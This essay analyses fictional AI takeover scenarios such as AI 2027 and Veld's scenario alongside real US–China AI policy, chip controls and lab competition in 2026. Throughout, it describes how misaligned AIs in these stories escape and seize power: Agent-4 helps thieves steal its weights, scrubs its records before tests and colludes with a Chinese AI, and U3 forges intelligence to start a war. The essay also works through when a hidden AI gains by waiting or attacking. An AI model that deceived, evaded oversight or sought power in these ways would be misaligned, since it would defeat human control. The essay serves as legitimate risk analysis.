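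In *AI 2027*, governments build infrastructure for the AI companies, add security and eventually negotiate treaties with one another. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, admired the story and thought that much of it would probably come true. But in *Import AI 408*, published less than two weeks after the story appeared, Clark (2025) described an "almost total absence of governments" from its centre. He found this understandable but deeply worrying, and called their minor role "ahistorical and bizarre" for such an important technology.

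Governments appear quite often in *AI 2027*, but Clark correctly complains that they don't direct the invention itself. The US Army ran the Manhattan Project, while the White House in *AI 2027* joins a committee at a private company after the dangerous model already exists. Clark seems to have meant this mostly as a warning about the world, though it could also be read as a flaw in the story. The events of 2026 partly support him. Washington now wants to see models before release and has persuaded companies to accept auditors, which goes beyond infrastructure and security, but private companies still decide what to build and when.

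A reader who commented on Veld's scenario for the AI Futures Project made nearly the opposite criticism. The reader thought even Veld's fairly modest government was too competent, because neither the public nor politicians would care enough. In the reader's view, four deaths in a hospital would be in the news for one day, and it might take around 10,000 deaths to produce the reaction Veld describes. Even then, the reader expected the government to choose the wrong policy.

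The Medicare breach counts against the first part of this. It apparently injured nobody, yet Albanese described it in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He said disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). A small incident can evidently get a national leader's attention, at least when the system belongs to the leader's own government. It's much less clear that such attention would lead to anything as demanding as Veld's law on handing over weights.

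Kokotajlo's team has since written *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which governments do much better. Kokotajlo told the Lawfare podcast that it is a recommendation, not a prediction. It is deliberately somewhat optimistic about officials' choices and assumes that the government does what the team recommends.

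## How rivalry between countries drives the plot

Fear of a foreign competitor is one reason officials in these stories let a dangerous AI keep running. Rivalry also gives a government a motive to steal the AI, and the theft spreads copies beyond the company that made it. The rivalry can turn into a war that leaves humanity too weak to resist the AI. When the two sides want peace, their AIs can use a treaty as cover.

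*AI 2027* and Veld's scenario use all of these except the war. The U3 story has a race, foreign copies and a war, but its machine-written abstract doesn't mention a treaty. Mukobi's story relies mainly on theft.

### Does a two-month lead rule out a pause?

In the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, American companies have 70% of the world's AI computing power in August 2027, including OpenBrain's 20%, while China has 10%. OpenBrain's research multiplier is 25, compared with 10 at China's DeepCent, which is two months behind. The White House believes it must keep developing stronger AI or suffer a catastrophic defeat by China.

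Suppose "two months behind" means that DeepCent, at its present speed, would take two months to get to where OpenBrain is now. At ten times the human pace, those two months equal 20 months of ordinary research. The table shows how the lead would change over the next month.

| What OpenBrain does | OpenBrain's progress | DeepCent's progress | Lead after a month | Time DeepCent needs to close it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
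| Continues at 25 times the human pace | 25 months | 10 months | 35 months | 3.5 months |
| Slows to 10 times | 10 months | 10 months | 20 months | 2 months |
| Stops | None | 10 months | 10 months | 1 month |

OpenBrain could therefore cut its speed by 60% and keep its lead, even without Beijing's agreement. It would still make ten months of progress every month. But DeepCent would speed up as its models improved, so the lead wouldn't last forever.

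If the lead comes under threat, the White House plans to use the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president emergency powers over private industry, to hand other American companies' datacentres to OpenBrain. That would raise OpenBrain's share of computing power to 50%, five times China's. Officials want to stay ahead, but the extra speed could also make up for time spent on safety.

A growing lead makes it easier to slow down and more tempting to keep racing. Another month at full speed adds six weeks to the time OpenBrain could later spend on safety, but it also adds 25 months' worth of progress for the safety researchers to understand. By September that progress includes Agent-4, the model they would most need the extra time for.

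China, which has half as much computing power as OpenBrain and faces new limits on buying chips, has good reason to want an arms control treaty. American diplomats also consider one, discussing whether both countries could halt research if someone found an AI going rogue, and noting that large datacentres are easy to spot. But the American government chooses to extend its lead instead, even though the race doesn't force it to, and China's overtures fail.

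An invented example shows why the leading country is harder to persuade to pause. Suppose a government values winning the race at 100, a joint pause at 60, and either losing the race or losing control of the AI at 0. If nobody loses control, it has a 90% chance of winning. Racing is then worth 90 × (1 − *r*), where *r* is the risk of losing control, so the government should prefer the pause only if *r* is more than a third. If its chance of winning were 70%, the threshold would fall to about one in seven. A trailing country with a 10% chance of winning should prefer the pause whatever the risk.

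On these numbers, as the lead grows, Washington has to be more worried before it will accept a deal. In the story it isn't very worried, because it trusts OpenBrain's assurances. A government that thought losing control was much worse than losing to China would agree to a deal sooner.

### What a stolen model changes

In *AI 2027*, Chinese leaders think they can probably steal OpenBrain's weights only once, because OpenBrain would notice and improve its security. They decide to wait for something better than Agent-1, and steal Agent-2 in February 2027. The US president retaliates by authorising cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little immediate damage. Both countries then move military forces around Taiwan.

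DeepCent is about six months behind in mid-2026 and two months behind in August 2027, so the theft seems to have helped. But if DeepCent worked at roughly the human pace in 2026, its lag measured in ordinary research grew from about six months to 20 over that year. OpenBrain has Agent-3 within a month of the theft, while DeepCent lacks the chips to keep up. Stealing a model gives a country a one-time gain, and its progress after that depends largely on computing power.

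In Mukobi's story, an anonymous group steals an early version of OpenAI's model in July 2024, along with documents explaining how it works. Browning believes the group had Russian support and suspects that public excitement about OpenAI's secret work prompted the attack. Russia probably gets the files first, but soon anyone can download them, and many more developers start building similar systems.

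Yet ALICE comes from DeepMind, which had made the key discovery itself and already had more computing power than its competitors. The theft puts more pressure on DeepMind to hurry, but ALICE might well have appeared anyway.

Veld gives the AI a part in the theft. By September 2027, Chinese attempts to steal OpenBrain's weights are common. In the AI Futures Project scenario, Agent-4, which does much of the company's security work, lets the next attempt succeed. If it simply escaped, it would lack enough computing power, a powerful ally and an excuse if caught. The thieves provide all three without knowing they had help. The least certain step comes next, when DeepCent's own model has to decide quickly that a more capable foreign AI is a better partner than its developers.

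### A war that starts with false intelligence

U3 uses fabricated intelligence to start a conventional war between major powers, according to the machine-written abstract of Clymer's story. The abstract doesn't name the countries or explain what they come to believe.

For such a war to start, leaders have to act on the false reports before anyone exposes them. Governments usually have several ways to check. In November 1979, American warning computers showed a large Soviet missile attack because someone had loaded data from a training exercise. Officers checked the satellites and radars, which showed no attack. U3 would have to deceive several sources at once, probably on both sides, and prevent a phone call between the two capitals from exposing the deception. This is somewhat more believable because U3 already has copies in rival countries.

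Governments have also gone to war on bad information. In August 1964, the United States reported a second North Vietnamese attack on its ships in the Gulf of Tonkin. The attack almost certainly never happened, but Congress authorised military force three days after the report. North Vietnam couldn't destroy American cities, though, and leaders have much more reason to check a report when a mistake could mean nuclear war.

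The war also has to stay conventional, at least for a while, because U3 needs its hidden industrial bases and the people who work for it to survive, and a large nuclear exchange could destroy both. So the leaders have to be careless enough to start a war on false evidence, yet hold back their nuclear weapons even when they are losing. This is possible, since countries can fight over a limited area and still fear escalation, but it would be hard to bring about. U3 might also control the outcome in some way that the abstract doesn't mention.

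The forgery would be more convincing if the countries were already close to fighting. By August 2027 in *AI 2027*, the White House has asked the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese datacentres, and hawks in Beijing want to move against Taiwan. Each side would readily believe almost any report of an imminent attack.

Keeping people in charge of weapons wouldn't prevent this. In November 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This could stop an AI from launching a major operation by itself, but it would do much less against U3, because a general who believes a forged report can give the order personally.

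### A treaty between AIs

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the United States and China reach an agreement, but their AIs arrange it by jointly designing a new AI called Consensus-1. After two years of sabotage and military threats, the agreement looks like a diplomatic success.

While the countries are rivals, each has a strong reason to look for faults in the other's AI. An agreement that ends the rivalry weakens that reason. It also provides an innocent explanation for cooperation between the two AIs that might have alarmed people earlier.

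Agreements between countries depend heavily on who checks compliance. The treaty that diplomats consider in August 2027 would start with large datacentres, which human inspectors could find and visit. The later agreement depends on the goals of a new AI, and by then only other AIs understand its design well enough to judge those goals. In Veld's scenario, Washington also considers a joint pause after ordering Agent-4 to shut down. It funds technology to confirm that nobody is using large groups of servers for AI research, but the technology isn't ready when Agent-4 escapes.

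Enforcing a treaty raises the same problem. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project scenario, one reader imagined a treaty that the AI Consensus-1 would enforce with a robotic police force. An AI that controlled such a force would have little need for a separate plan to take power.

A deal with an AI isn't always a disaster in these stories. The more hopeful ending of *AI 2027* also has a misaligned Chinese superintelligence, which agrees to cooperate in return for resources in distant space. The American AI is more capable and does what its overseers want, so people have at least one strong system on their side when they negotiate.

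### Could the rivals restrain each other?

Countries might prevent a takeover by threatening each other's AI projects. If Beijing could credibly threaten OpenBrain's datacentres, Washington would have to slow down or negotiate. Scott Alexander, in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, imagines the United States on course to reach superintelligence three months before China. China might then consider something drastic, such as attacking American datacentres. In the best case, the danger would lead to a deal.

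In *AI 2027*, the threats between the United States and China come to nothing. China's options are also worse than they look. More than 80% of American AI chips come from the Taiwanese company TSMC, so an attack on Taiwan would cut off new supplies, but the chips already in American datacentres would keep working through the few months that matter. A strike on the datacentres would work faster but risk a war between nuclear powers.

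Deterrence also requires each side to know roughly what the other is doing. The White House catches the last Chinese spy at OpenBrain in August, which protects the company's secrets but leaves Beijing unsure when to act. Threatening another country's datacentres doesn't deter an AI that has already spread elsewhere.

Specialists haven't settled how advanced AI would affect the nuclear balance that such threats rely on. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, considers whether AI would change that balance fundamentally or mainly make destructive abilities available to more people.

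A more hopeful argument is that neither government wants to lose control. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that, by China's account of the talks, Xi told Trump in September 2026 that their countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI. Veld's White House similarly reasons that if it raced ahead with a misaligned AI, the AI would win rather than either country.

That reasoning works only if both governments believe the AI is misaligned. In Veld's scenario, Chinese researchers rely on DeepCent's model to interpret the American test results, and the model is secretly working with Agent-4. Most of the experts are unsure but lean towards thinking Agent-4 is the better aligned of the two American systems. They suspect Washington shut it down because it wouldn't support American dominance. The two countries still have a common interest, but they no longer agree on the facts.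 This is a good reply to the argument, and it suggests a remedy, which is for the two sides to agree on tests before either needs the results.

Some critics think treating AI as a race helps to create one. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that America's aggressive approach to China risks starting a conflict and undermines progress towards a global safety framework. *AI 2027* could add to the problem. Rodriguez and Cox say that millions of people have read it, including Vice President JD Vance. An official could come away thinking mainly that China will steal the model weights and that America has only a two-month lead. Kokotajlo and colleagues also give Beijing's overtures a single sentence, so readers see much more of the race than of diplomacy.

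The rivalry in these stories also exists outside fiction. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) reports that Trump has said beating China is the main thing that matters in AI. In a Hoover Institution paper, the historian Niall Ferguson describes two barely controlled races, one between a few companies and one between two superpowers. Ferguson (2026) wrote in June that there was little sign of an arms control agreement.

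Kokotajlo's team doesn't recommend racing either. In July 2026, it called for the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown", according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Companies in several countries would develop AI slowly and disclose everything except the weights, so that outsiders could check their work. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the two governments ban runaway intelligence explosions and superintelligence arrives in 2040. This doesn't undo any effect *AI 2027* had, but it makes that story hard to read as an argument for speeding up.

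### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

The gap between Chinese and American models depends on the test. On 20 July, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported that analysts thought Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, could narrow the gap within "weeks". Three days later, the American and British governments' AI testing institutes published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

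EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that by December, a newer version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had matched a closed American model within 93 days. That is about half the six-month gap that *AI 2027* gives for the middle of the year. But Kimi was still 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on another index, so 93 days probably understates how far behind China is. American companies also have stronger models that they haven't released.

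In Mukobi's story, a powerful model becomes available to everyone through a crime. Moonshot, which publishes its weights, deliberately released a model that was only somewhat behind the best. Theft would still matter for the most advanced systems.

American chip policy closely resembles the policy in *AI 2027*. The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. The best chip that Chinese buyers can get with a licence is Nvidia's second-tier H200, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had ordered few of them while they tried to develop their own. He thought China was "probably many years behind" in chips, AsiaOne reported. *AI 2027* puts the gap at about three years.

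Chinese companies could also rent advanced chips in other countries. In November, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), issued a rule meant to prevent this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it took effect on 19 November. It requires licences for advanced chips in datacentres that provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China, and for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), overseas datacentres serving Chinese customers must identify who is using them.

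The rule could slow Chinese AI development, but the White House was also trying to protect its relationship with Beijing. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on one suspected chip smuggler to avoid a "blow up" with China. Officials in *AI 2027* never seem to face this conflict between trade and security, though it could make a real government less single-minded about racing.

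The two governments are also talking more than their fictional counterparts. At their September summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to discuss AI regularly and to set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. The White House announced that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese government's text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still uses the term "AI".

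Bessent said in November that he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This may be the most useful part of their cooperation, because it could give both governments evidence they trust before a crisis like the one over Agent-4.

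None of the reported commitments limits how powerful an AI either country may build. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails that could make America lose its lead. *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026) reported that both presidents had rejected recent calls from the American technology industry to slow down. They planned to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

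According to Berkowitz, it also wasn't clear in September which incidents would be serious enough to report through the new channel. Even with a clear rule, a government can report only the incidents it knows about. OpenAI's delay in telling Australia about the Medicare breach was longer than the American lead in *AI 2027*.

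## What happens to the other AI developers

In *AI 2027*, American companies other than OpenBrain own half of the world's AI computing power in August 2027, while China has a tenth. Another American company therefore seems at least as likely as a Chinese one to end OpenBrain's lead, but the White House worries much more about China.

An author who wants a single AI to win has to deal with the other AI developers. The simplest way is never to give them a comparable system. If they do have one, the leader can pull further ahead, the government can give the leader the other companies' computers, or the competing AIs can join forces.

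| Story | Other developers | What becomes of them |
|---|---|---|
| U3 story | The machine-written abstract mentions none with a comparable system | Unknown |
| Sable's story | None has an AI as smart as Sable | They don't affect the ending |
| "Scale Was All We Needed, At First" | OpenAI, Anthropic and others have systems like DeepMind's | The story stops before they respond to ALICE's escape |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Three to nine months behind OpenBrain at first | OpenBrain pulls away |
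| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | The same companies | The president closes five of their projects and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain |
| Veld's scenario | Two American companies are one month behind | They merge and get most of OpenBrain's computing power, while two misaligned AIs join forces |

In the abstract of Clymer's story, copies of U3 reach rival countries and networks outside anyone's control. Those copies aren't competitors, so they don't explain why no other company builds something similar to U3 in two years.

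### How OpenBrain pulls away

In Kokotajlo and colleagues' story, competitors publicly catch up with OpenBrain several times. In early 2026, several companies match its older model, Agent-0, and OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-1. Late that year, the others seem to be catching up again, so OpenBrain releases a version of Agent-1 that costs a tenth as much. In July 2027, the competitors release models close to what OpenBrain had in January. They also ask for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but the president already supports the company.

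The other developers are about six calendar months behind OpenBrain, well within the original range. But OpenBrain's research multiplier rose from 3 in January to 10 in June, so its lead has grown to somewhere between 18 and 60 months of ordinary research.

That comparison is between the models the other companies have released and those OpenBrain had in private. The other companies may have better models that they haven't released, although they would probably lobby less desperately if they did.

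One reader of *AI 2027* thought it was a mistake to give one company such a clear lead. The reader argued that the real companies are close together, and that what one learns soon reaches the others because researchers change jobs, publish results and talk at parties. A member of the *AI 2027* team replied that the race had turned out closer than they'd realised, but he still thought it reasonable to expect one company to lead by a couple of months within a few years.

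The scenario includes these leaks. Until May 2027, OpenBrain's employees go to parties and share houses with people from other AI companies. Then the government introduces security clearances, and later wiretaps, to keep secrets from China. The same measures would also keep them from American competitors. That secrecy makes OpenBrain's growing lead more believable, at least for the last few months of the race.

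### When the government chooses the leader

Even if the White House in *AI 2027* used its emergency powers to hand other companies' datacentres to OpenBrain, the remaining American owners would have 20% of the world's AI computing power. That is twice China's share, though it would probably be spread across different sites and companies.

*SE Gyges response to AI 2027* quotes the passage from the slowdown ending in which the president shuts down the AI projects of the five leading American competitors and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The critic reads the scenario mainly as a version of OpenAI's business plan, and points out that any company would love the government to liquidate its competitors and let it absorb their staff and hardware.

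Kokotajlo and colleagues invented OpenBrain partly to avoid singling out a real company, and they don't recommend either ending. The criticism is still useful, because a company in the lead could propose much the same plan on national security grounds.

The plan is also dangerous if the leader's AI is misaligned. The government would be giving that AI more computing power while closing the companies most able to build an alternative. In Veld's scenario, the president instead uses the same emergency powers to sell most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris, whose AI has done better in testing. Elaris soon has more than 300,000 automated researchers at work and spends 20% of its computing power on alignment and control, compared with 3% at OpenBrain in August. The sale is possible only because OpenBrain still has a strong competitor in November.

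### What the other labs do after ALICE escapes

Mukobi keeps the competitors in the story. OpenAI and DeepMind make similar discoveries in January 2024. By the summer Anthropic has a goal-driven model too, probably because scientists talk to one another and change jobs. Google shares some of its computing power with Anthropic. Meta and some less careful start-ups are working on the same thing, and the theft in July brings in many more.

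Some of OpenAI's safety researchers stay at the company in June because they hope it will build the first human-level AI and use its lead to align that AI. Their plan fails when DeepMind builds one first.

After ALICE escapes, DeepMind turns its efforts to disabling it. Hundreds of DeepMind employees sign a statement expressing regret and asking other companies to pause and help governments contain the AI. In his briefing about two weeks later, Browning doesn't tell Yarden whether anyone has paused.

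OpenAI's system may not be far behind. The company was already trying to automate its research in June, and DeepMind was only halfway to automating its own in August. What happens next depends heavily on what OpenAI and the other developers do.

If the other developers all pause, no competitor's AI will catch up with ALICE for a while, which would suit ALICE very well. Mukobi doesn't reveal what ALICE demands from the president, but stopping the other labs would be a sensible demand. The pause would help people only if they used the time to contain ALICE.

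If the other developers continue, their models might well develop the same faults, since their training methods are similar. A second escaped AI would need the same computers, money and materials as ALICE, and the two might fight over them or work together.

A model that stays in its company's datacentres has a big advantage over ALICE, which still has to find more computing power. OpenAI already has plenty, so if its research also sped up dozens of times, its system might overtake ALICE within weeks.

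Yarden could ask OpenAI or Anthropic to use their models to look for ALICE, and those might be the only tools good enough for the job. She would first have to find out whether she could trust the models, but in the story researchers still can't detect deception in models of that size. Unlike ALICE, these models haven't gone rogue, but that might be only because they haven't had the opportunity.

The story therefore ends with several strong AIs in the world, or nearly so. If ALICE goes on to win, Mukobi would still have to explain how it beat the others.

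### AlphaGo, ChatGPT and the first AI across the line

Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this problem by making Sable smarter than any other AI. They expect one system to cross an important threshold before the rest, a view that relies heavily on their examples of AlphaGo and ChatGPT. They also found a story with one AI easier to write, which is a good reason for a novelist but isn't evidence about the world.

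DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in March 2016. A year later, a program from the Chinese company Tencent won a major computer Go tournament. In 2018, Facebook published one that beat several top professionals. DeepMind's lead lasted a year or so, and AlphaGo couldn't hold back other developers during that time because it could only play Go.

ChatGPT's lead was even shorter. OpenAI released it in November 2022, and Google and Anthropic had both released competing chatbots by the end of March 2023. ChatGPT looked unique partly because Anthropic, which had finished training an early version of its chatbot, Claude, in the summer of 2022, had decided not to release it yet.

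Being first with ChatGPT had an enormous effect, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect, but its success also helped to create competitors by encouraging other companies to spend more on catching up.

*Why did you tell a story with only one AI* anticipates the objection that other developers weren't far behind, and replies that similar systems can have very different effects. The reply is correct, but whether a short lead is decisive depends on how much the leader can do with it. Suppose the next company crosses the threshold four months after the first. If the first company's research runs at 50 times the ordinary pace, it makes nearly 17 years of progress in that time. If its research only doubles in speed, it makes eight months of progress, and the others could probably still catch up.

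We can't tell from AlphaGo and ChatGPT which of these to expect, because neither did much to speed up the research that produced it. They show that one system can reach a milestone first, but not that it will stay ahead.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't think their wider argument needs a threshold. They expect a group of cooperating AIs would also leave nothing for people, unless one of the AIs already cared about us. Veld's scenario is largely about that exception.

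### Two competitors one month behind

Veld thought early 2026 looked more like a contest between several companies than like OpenBrain's dominance in *AI 2027*. In the AI Futures Project scenario, OpenBrain therefore begins 2027 only a month ahead of NeuroMorph and Elaris. Elaris has the most reliable personal assistant, NeuroMorph leads on nearly every coding test, and OpenBrain has the best automated researcher.

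Veld expects a close race to have three main effects. The first is stronger pressure to keep going. Elaris has more computing power than OpenBrain but falls behind because its AI reasons in readable text, which is slower. Elaris eventually switches to the number-based reasoning it had avoided as too hard to check, although by then NeuroMorph's research has made that method safer.

This pressure barely affects the companies' safety budgets. By August, NeuroMorph uses 9% of its computing power for safety, Elaris 7% and OpenBrain 3%. Veld says he gave the effect little weight because OpenBrain already uses only 3% in *AI 2027*, so a closer race couldn't make matters much worse there. A company that starts with a larger safety budget would have more to cut.

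The second effect is that companies release models to the public earlier. Some executives want to keep their best models for research, or give engineers more time to fix faults. Others argue that the company can't pay for more datacentres without customers, and that the first product on the market will attract the most money. The second group wins, and the early releases prepare the public to take the leaked memo about Agent-4 seriously.

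The third effect is more variety. Having more companies makes it more likely that at least one builds an aligned AI, and also that at least one builds a misaligned one. Suppose each company independently has a 30% chance of building an aligned AI and a 70% chance of building a misaligned one. With three companies, the chance of at least one aligned AI rises from 30% to 66%, but the chance of at least one misaligned AI rises from 70% to 97%.

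Real companies use similar methods and hire one another's staff, so they aren't independent. If their methods share a flaw, three companies may all build misaligned AIs. Shared knowledge can also help, as when Elaris uses NeuroMorph's research to build Elara-3.

The race is close at first, but by summer OpenBrain's lead is growing, so the heads of NeuroMorph and Elaris are discussing a merger. After the memo leaks in October, Elaris takes over NeuroMorph, giving NeuroMorph's shareholders a 40% stake and making its chief executive president of the new company. A month later the government sells Elaris most of OpenBrain's computing power, which leaves Veld with practically one American competitor at the end of the year instead of three.

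The AIs also merge. When Agent-4 reaches China, DeepCent's model, Deep-1, secretly proposes to cooperate. Each would seize power alone if it could, so they combine hundreds of thousands of copies into one organisation in which neither can manage without the other. This explains collusion better than assuming that misaligned AIs will get along, but it requires each to judge very quickly that the other cannot leave the arrangement.

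### Would an aligned AI win?

Veld gives each kind of AI two advantages. An aligned AI can tell the truth, so it doesn't have to keep a false story consistent with everything investigators might find. It can also expect support from people once they work out which AI deserves it. In the scenario, they give Elara-3 computing power, which eventually lets it overtake both Agent-4 and DeepCent's model.

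A misaligned AI can attack in any field where attacking is easier than defending, while an AI trained to be harmless can only try to protect people. A misaligned AI can also act without permission. For example, Agent-4 secretly helps criminal groups so that governments will want its help against crime. Elara-3 would probably not consider this, and if it did, it would have to ask its developer or the government first.

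The misaligned side's advantages take effect sooner. Agent-4 removes the most damaging evidence from its records before the tests in October, which helps leave the human experts uncertain. The truth would probably have come out eventually, but the president has only weeks. Turning computing power into a better model also takes time. Veld thinks Agent-4 and its partner would have taken over if they had had more time before Elara-3 overtook them.

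Honesty also gives the aligned side a benefit that grows over time. Elara-2 is truthful about its own behaviour, so its developers notice when its goals begin to drift and can correct them before training Elara-3. Veld admits that this can fail, because other goals that form during training may outweigh honesty.

The number of companies therefore matters less than which one is ahead and for how long. A second AI protects people only if it is aligned, has enough computing power and gets permission to act in time. One reader suggested that the next scenario name real companies, since each behaves differently and the result could depend on which one leads and which comes second. Such a scenario would be awkward to publish, but the suggestion follows from Veld's analysis.

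### An AI that waits gets more rivals

A critic of slow takeover stories has argued on a discussion forum that they tend to turn into fights between AIs. In the usual slow story, a misaligned AI hides for years while it gathers power. Meanwhile, companies keep building other AIs with different goals, and any of these AIs could ruin its plans. Even an updated version of the same AI might be an enemy if the update changed its goals.

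If an AI has a chance *P* of defeating humanity, and *N* equally strong AIs, including itself, then fight for control, its chance of ending up in charge is *P*/*N*. Waiting raises both numbers, so it helps the AI only if *P* grows by a larger factor than *N*.

Suppose, using invented growth rates, that *P* starts at 1% and doubles every year, while *N* starts at one and grows by half every year. After six years the AI has a 64% chance against humanity and about 11 AIs to contend with, so its overall chance has risen from 1% to 5.6%, and it should wait. If the two growth rates were swapped, its overall chance would fall to about 0.2% over the same period, and it would do best to attack immediately.

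A slowly improving AI might therefore attack when it was almost sure to fail. The critic concludes that a slow takeover would probably come with many warning shots, as some AIs attacked too early and others sabotaged or informed on their competitors. An AI might even encourage people to worry about AI safety so that they would stop building new AIs. A pause might suit ALICE for the same reason.

The critic thinks an alliance between the AIs would be unstable. In his example, two AIs that both wait each have a score of 50. If one attacks first, it gets 51 and its victim gets 10, and if both attack, each gets 20. Each AI therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does. But if attacking first were worth 49 instead of 51, two AIs that trusted each other could safely wait. Readers also objected that AIs might agree on a compromise between their goals.

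The critic accepts that the argument matters little if an AI becomes overpowering within months, and a two-year takeover is nearly that fast. But the argument still helps explain the plots. Consensus-1 can wait until 2030 because OpenBrain has left its American competitors behind and the Chinese AI has joined in, so *N* has stopped growing. Agent-4 deals with the problem of updated versions by designing Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's goals.

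Veld's misaligned AIs put their chance of a takeover at only 10% in November, but they expect Elara-3 to overtake them if they wait. They try to push countries into a war, then settle for a deal when that fails. U3 also spends months in hiding, so a full account of its success would need to include what other developers were building during that time.

### Close in public, unknown in private

In late 2026, the best public models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are fairly close in capability. This looks more like Veld's three-company race than OpenBrain's lead of three to nine months. But the companies have better models than the public ones.

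*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to make them safe enough to release. Some people inside and outside the companies were discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only, or whether to train new ones at all.

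Two companies can have equally good public models while one is well ahead in private. Suppose one company's best internal model is a month ahead of its public model, while the other's is four months ahead. The second company then leads by three months, and nobody outside can tell. If its research runs at twice the ordinary pace, those three months equal six months of ordinary progress.

Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the gap between internal and public models to grow. As progress speeds up, the same delay before release means a larger difference in ability, and the delay may also get longer. A public release requires safeguards, a usable product, legal work and extra training for tasks such as designing slides, none of which an AI needs to do AI research. New models could also become unpopular as they replace more workers.

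The leader may have the strongest reasons to keep its best model private, since it could gain more from reaching superintelligence first than from selling that model. Companies that are behind still need customers and investors, so they have more reason to release their best. The public models could then look equally good just as the leader was pulling away. In *AI 2027*, something like this happens in July 2027, when OpenBrain's competitors release new models and OpenBrain responds with Agent-3-mini, which is weaker than the model it uses internally.

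The doubling that Lifland and colleagues used to revise their forecasts doesn't show whether the race is still close either, because METR measured it inside Anthropic. The race could be as close as before if OpenAI and Google sped up by the same amount. Otherwise, Anthropic might be gaining on them even while the three companies' public products look much the same.

There is some evidence that at least two companies have very strong internal models. According to Mills, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems. Given these results, it is unlikely that either company is far behind in mathematics. They are weaker evidence of which company has the better automated researcher. Google's position is harder to judge because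 Mills's sources were describing Anthropic and OpenAI.

Patel proposes that no company should use a model to build its successor until the public has had access to that model for at least 90 days. A company that was a month behind would probably stay a month behind, because it would have to wait 90 days too. But the rule would slow the acceleration that makes a month's lead so valuable, and outsiders would have a much better idea of who was ahead.

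One objection is that some models may be too dangerous to release. Patel replies that a company that can't trust a model with the public certainly shouldn't trust it to build the next one. An Anthropic spokesperson similarly told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Agent-4, for example, is dangerous even though OpenBrain never releases it.

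## Does a lead have to end in one winner?

Even if outsiders knew which company was ahead in late 2026, it wouldn't follow that this company, or its AI, would end up running the world. The two-year stories get from a lead to a single winner by an argument with four premises:

1. One AI system gets ahead of the others.
2. Its lead grows faster than anyone can close it.
3. It turns the lead into physical power before anyone responds effectively.
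4. It beats or absorbs the rivals that remain.

The conclusion is a singleton, a world with one decision-maker at the top. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, should give the whole sequence about a 41% chance. But a singleton could also form another way. Most of these premises fail in Veld's scenario, and it still ends with one AI that nobody can overrule.

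### Getting ahead and staying ahead

A lead in AI can be too small to matter. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a very advanced AI might defeat opponents who had only today's AI, but not opponents whose AI was only slightly less advanced. If ability rises in small steps, there may be no single decisive step. The leader might also need to undermine other countries' nuclear deterrents, which is much harder than being the best at AI research.

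The usual reply is that a fast takeoff turns a short lead into a large gap in ability. In *AI 2027 Response*, Gatlen points out that *AI 2027* applies this unevenly. American companies a few months behind OpenBrain drop out of the story, while DeepCent, also a few months behind, stays strong enough to bargain. The difference is partly explained by DeepCent's stolen model and its share of China's AI computing power, which is almost all of it. If so, theft and government policy help decide who stays in the race, along with the speed of takeoff.

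Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, give an economic reason to expect leads to grow. A company can copy software perfectly at almost no cost and run it on all its hardware, which nobody can do with a human brain. They expect small differences between AI systems to compound through extra computing power and self-improvement, until one system may dominate the rest.

Compounding alone doesn't widen a percentage lead, though. Suppose one AI is 10% more capable than another and both double in ability every year. After ten years, the leader is still only 10% ahead. The percentage gap widens if a more capable AI also improves at a higher rate. Suppose instead that each AI's growth rate rises in proportion to its ability, starting at 100% a year for the follower and 110% for the leader. After about ten months the leader is 83% ahead, and a little over a month later it is eleven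 times as capable. But the follower reaches that level only about a month after the leader does. If both then hit a limit, the leader has had a few weeks to do something decisive.

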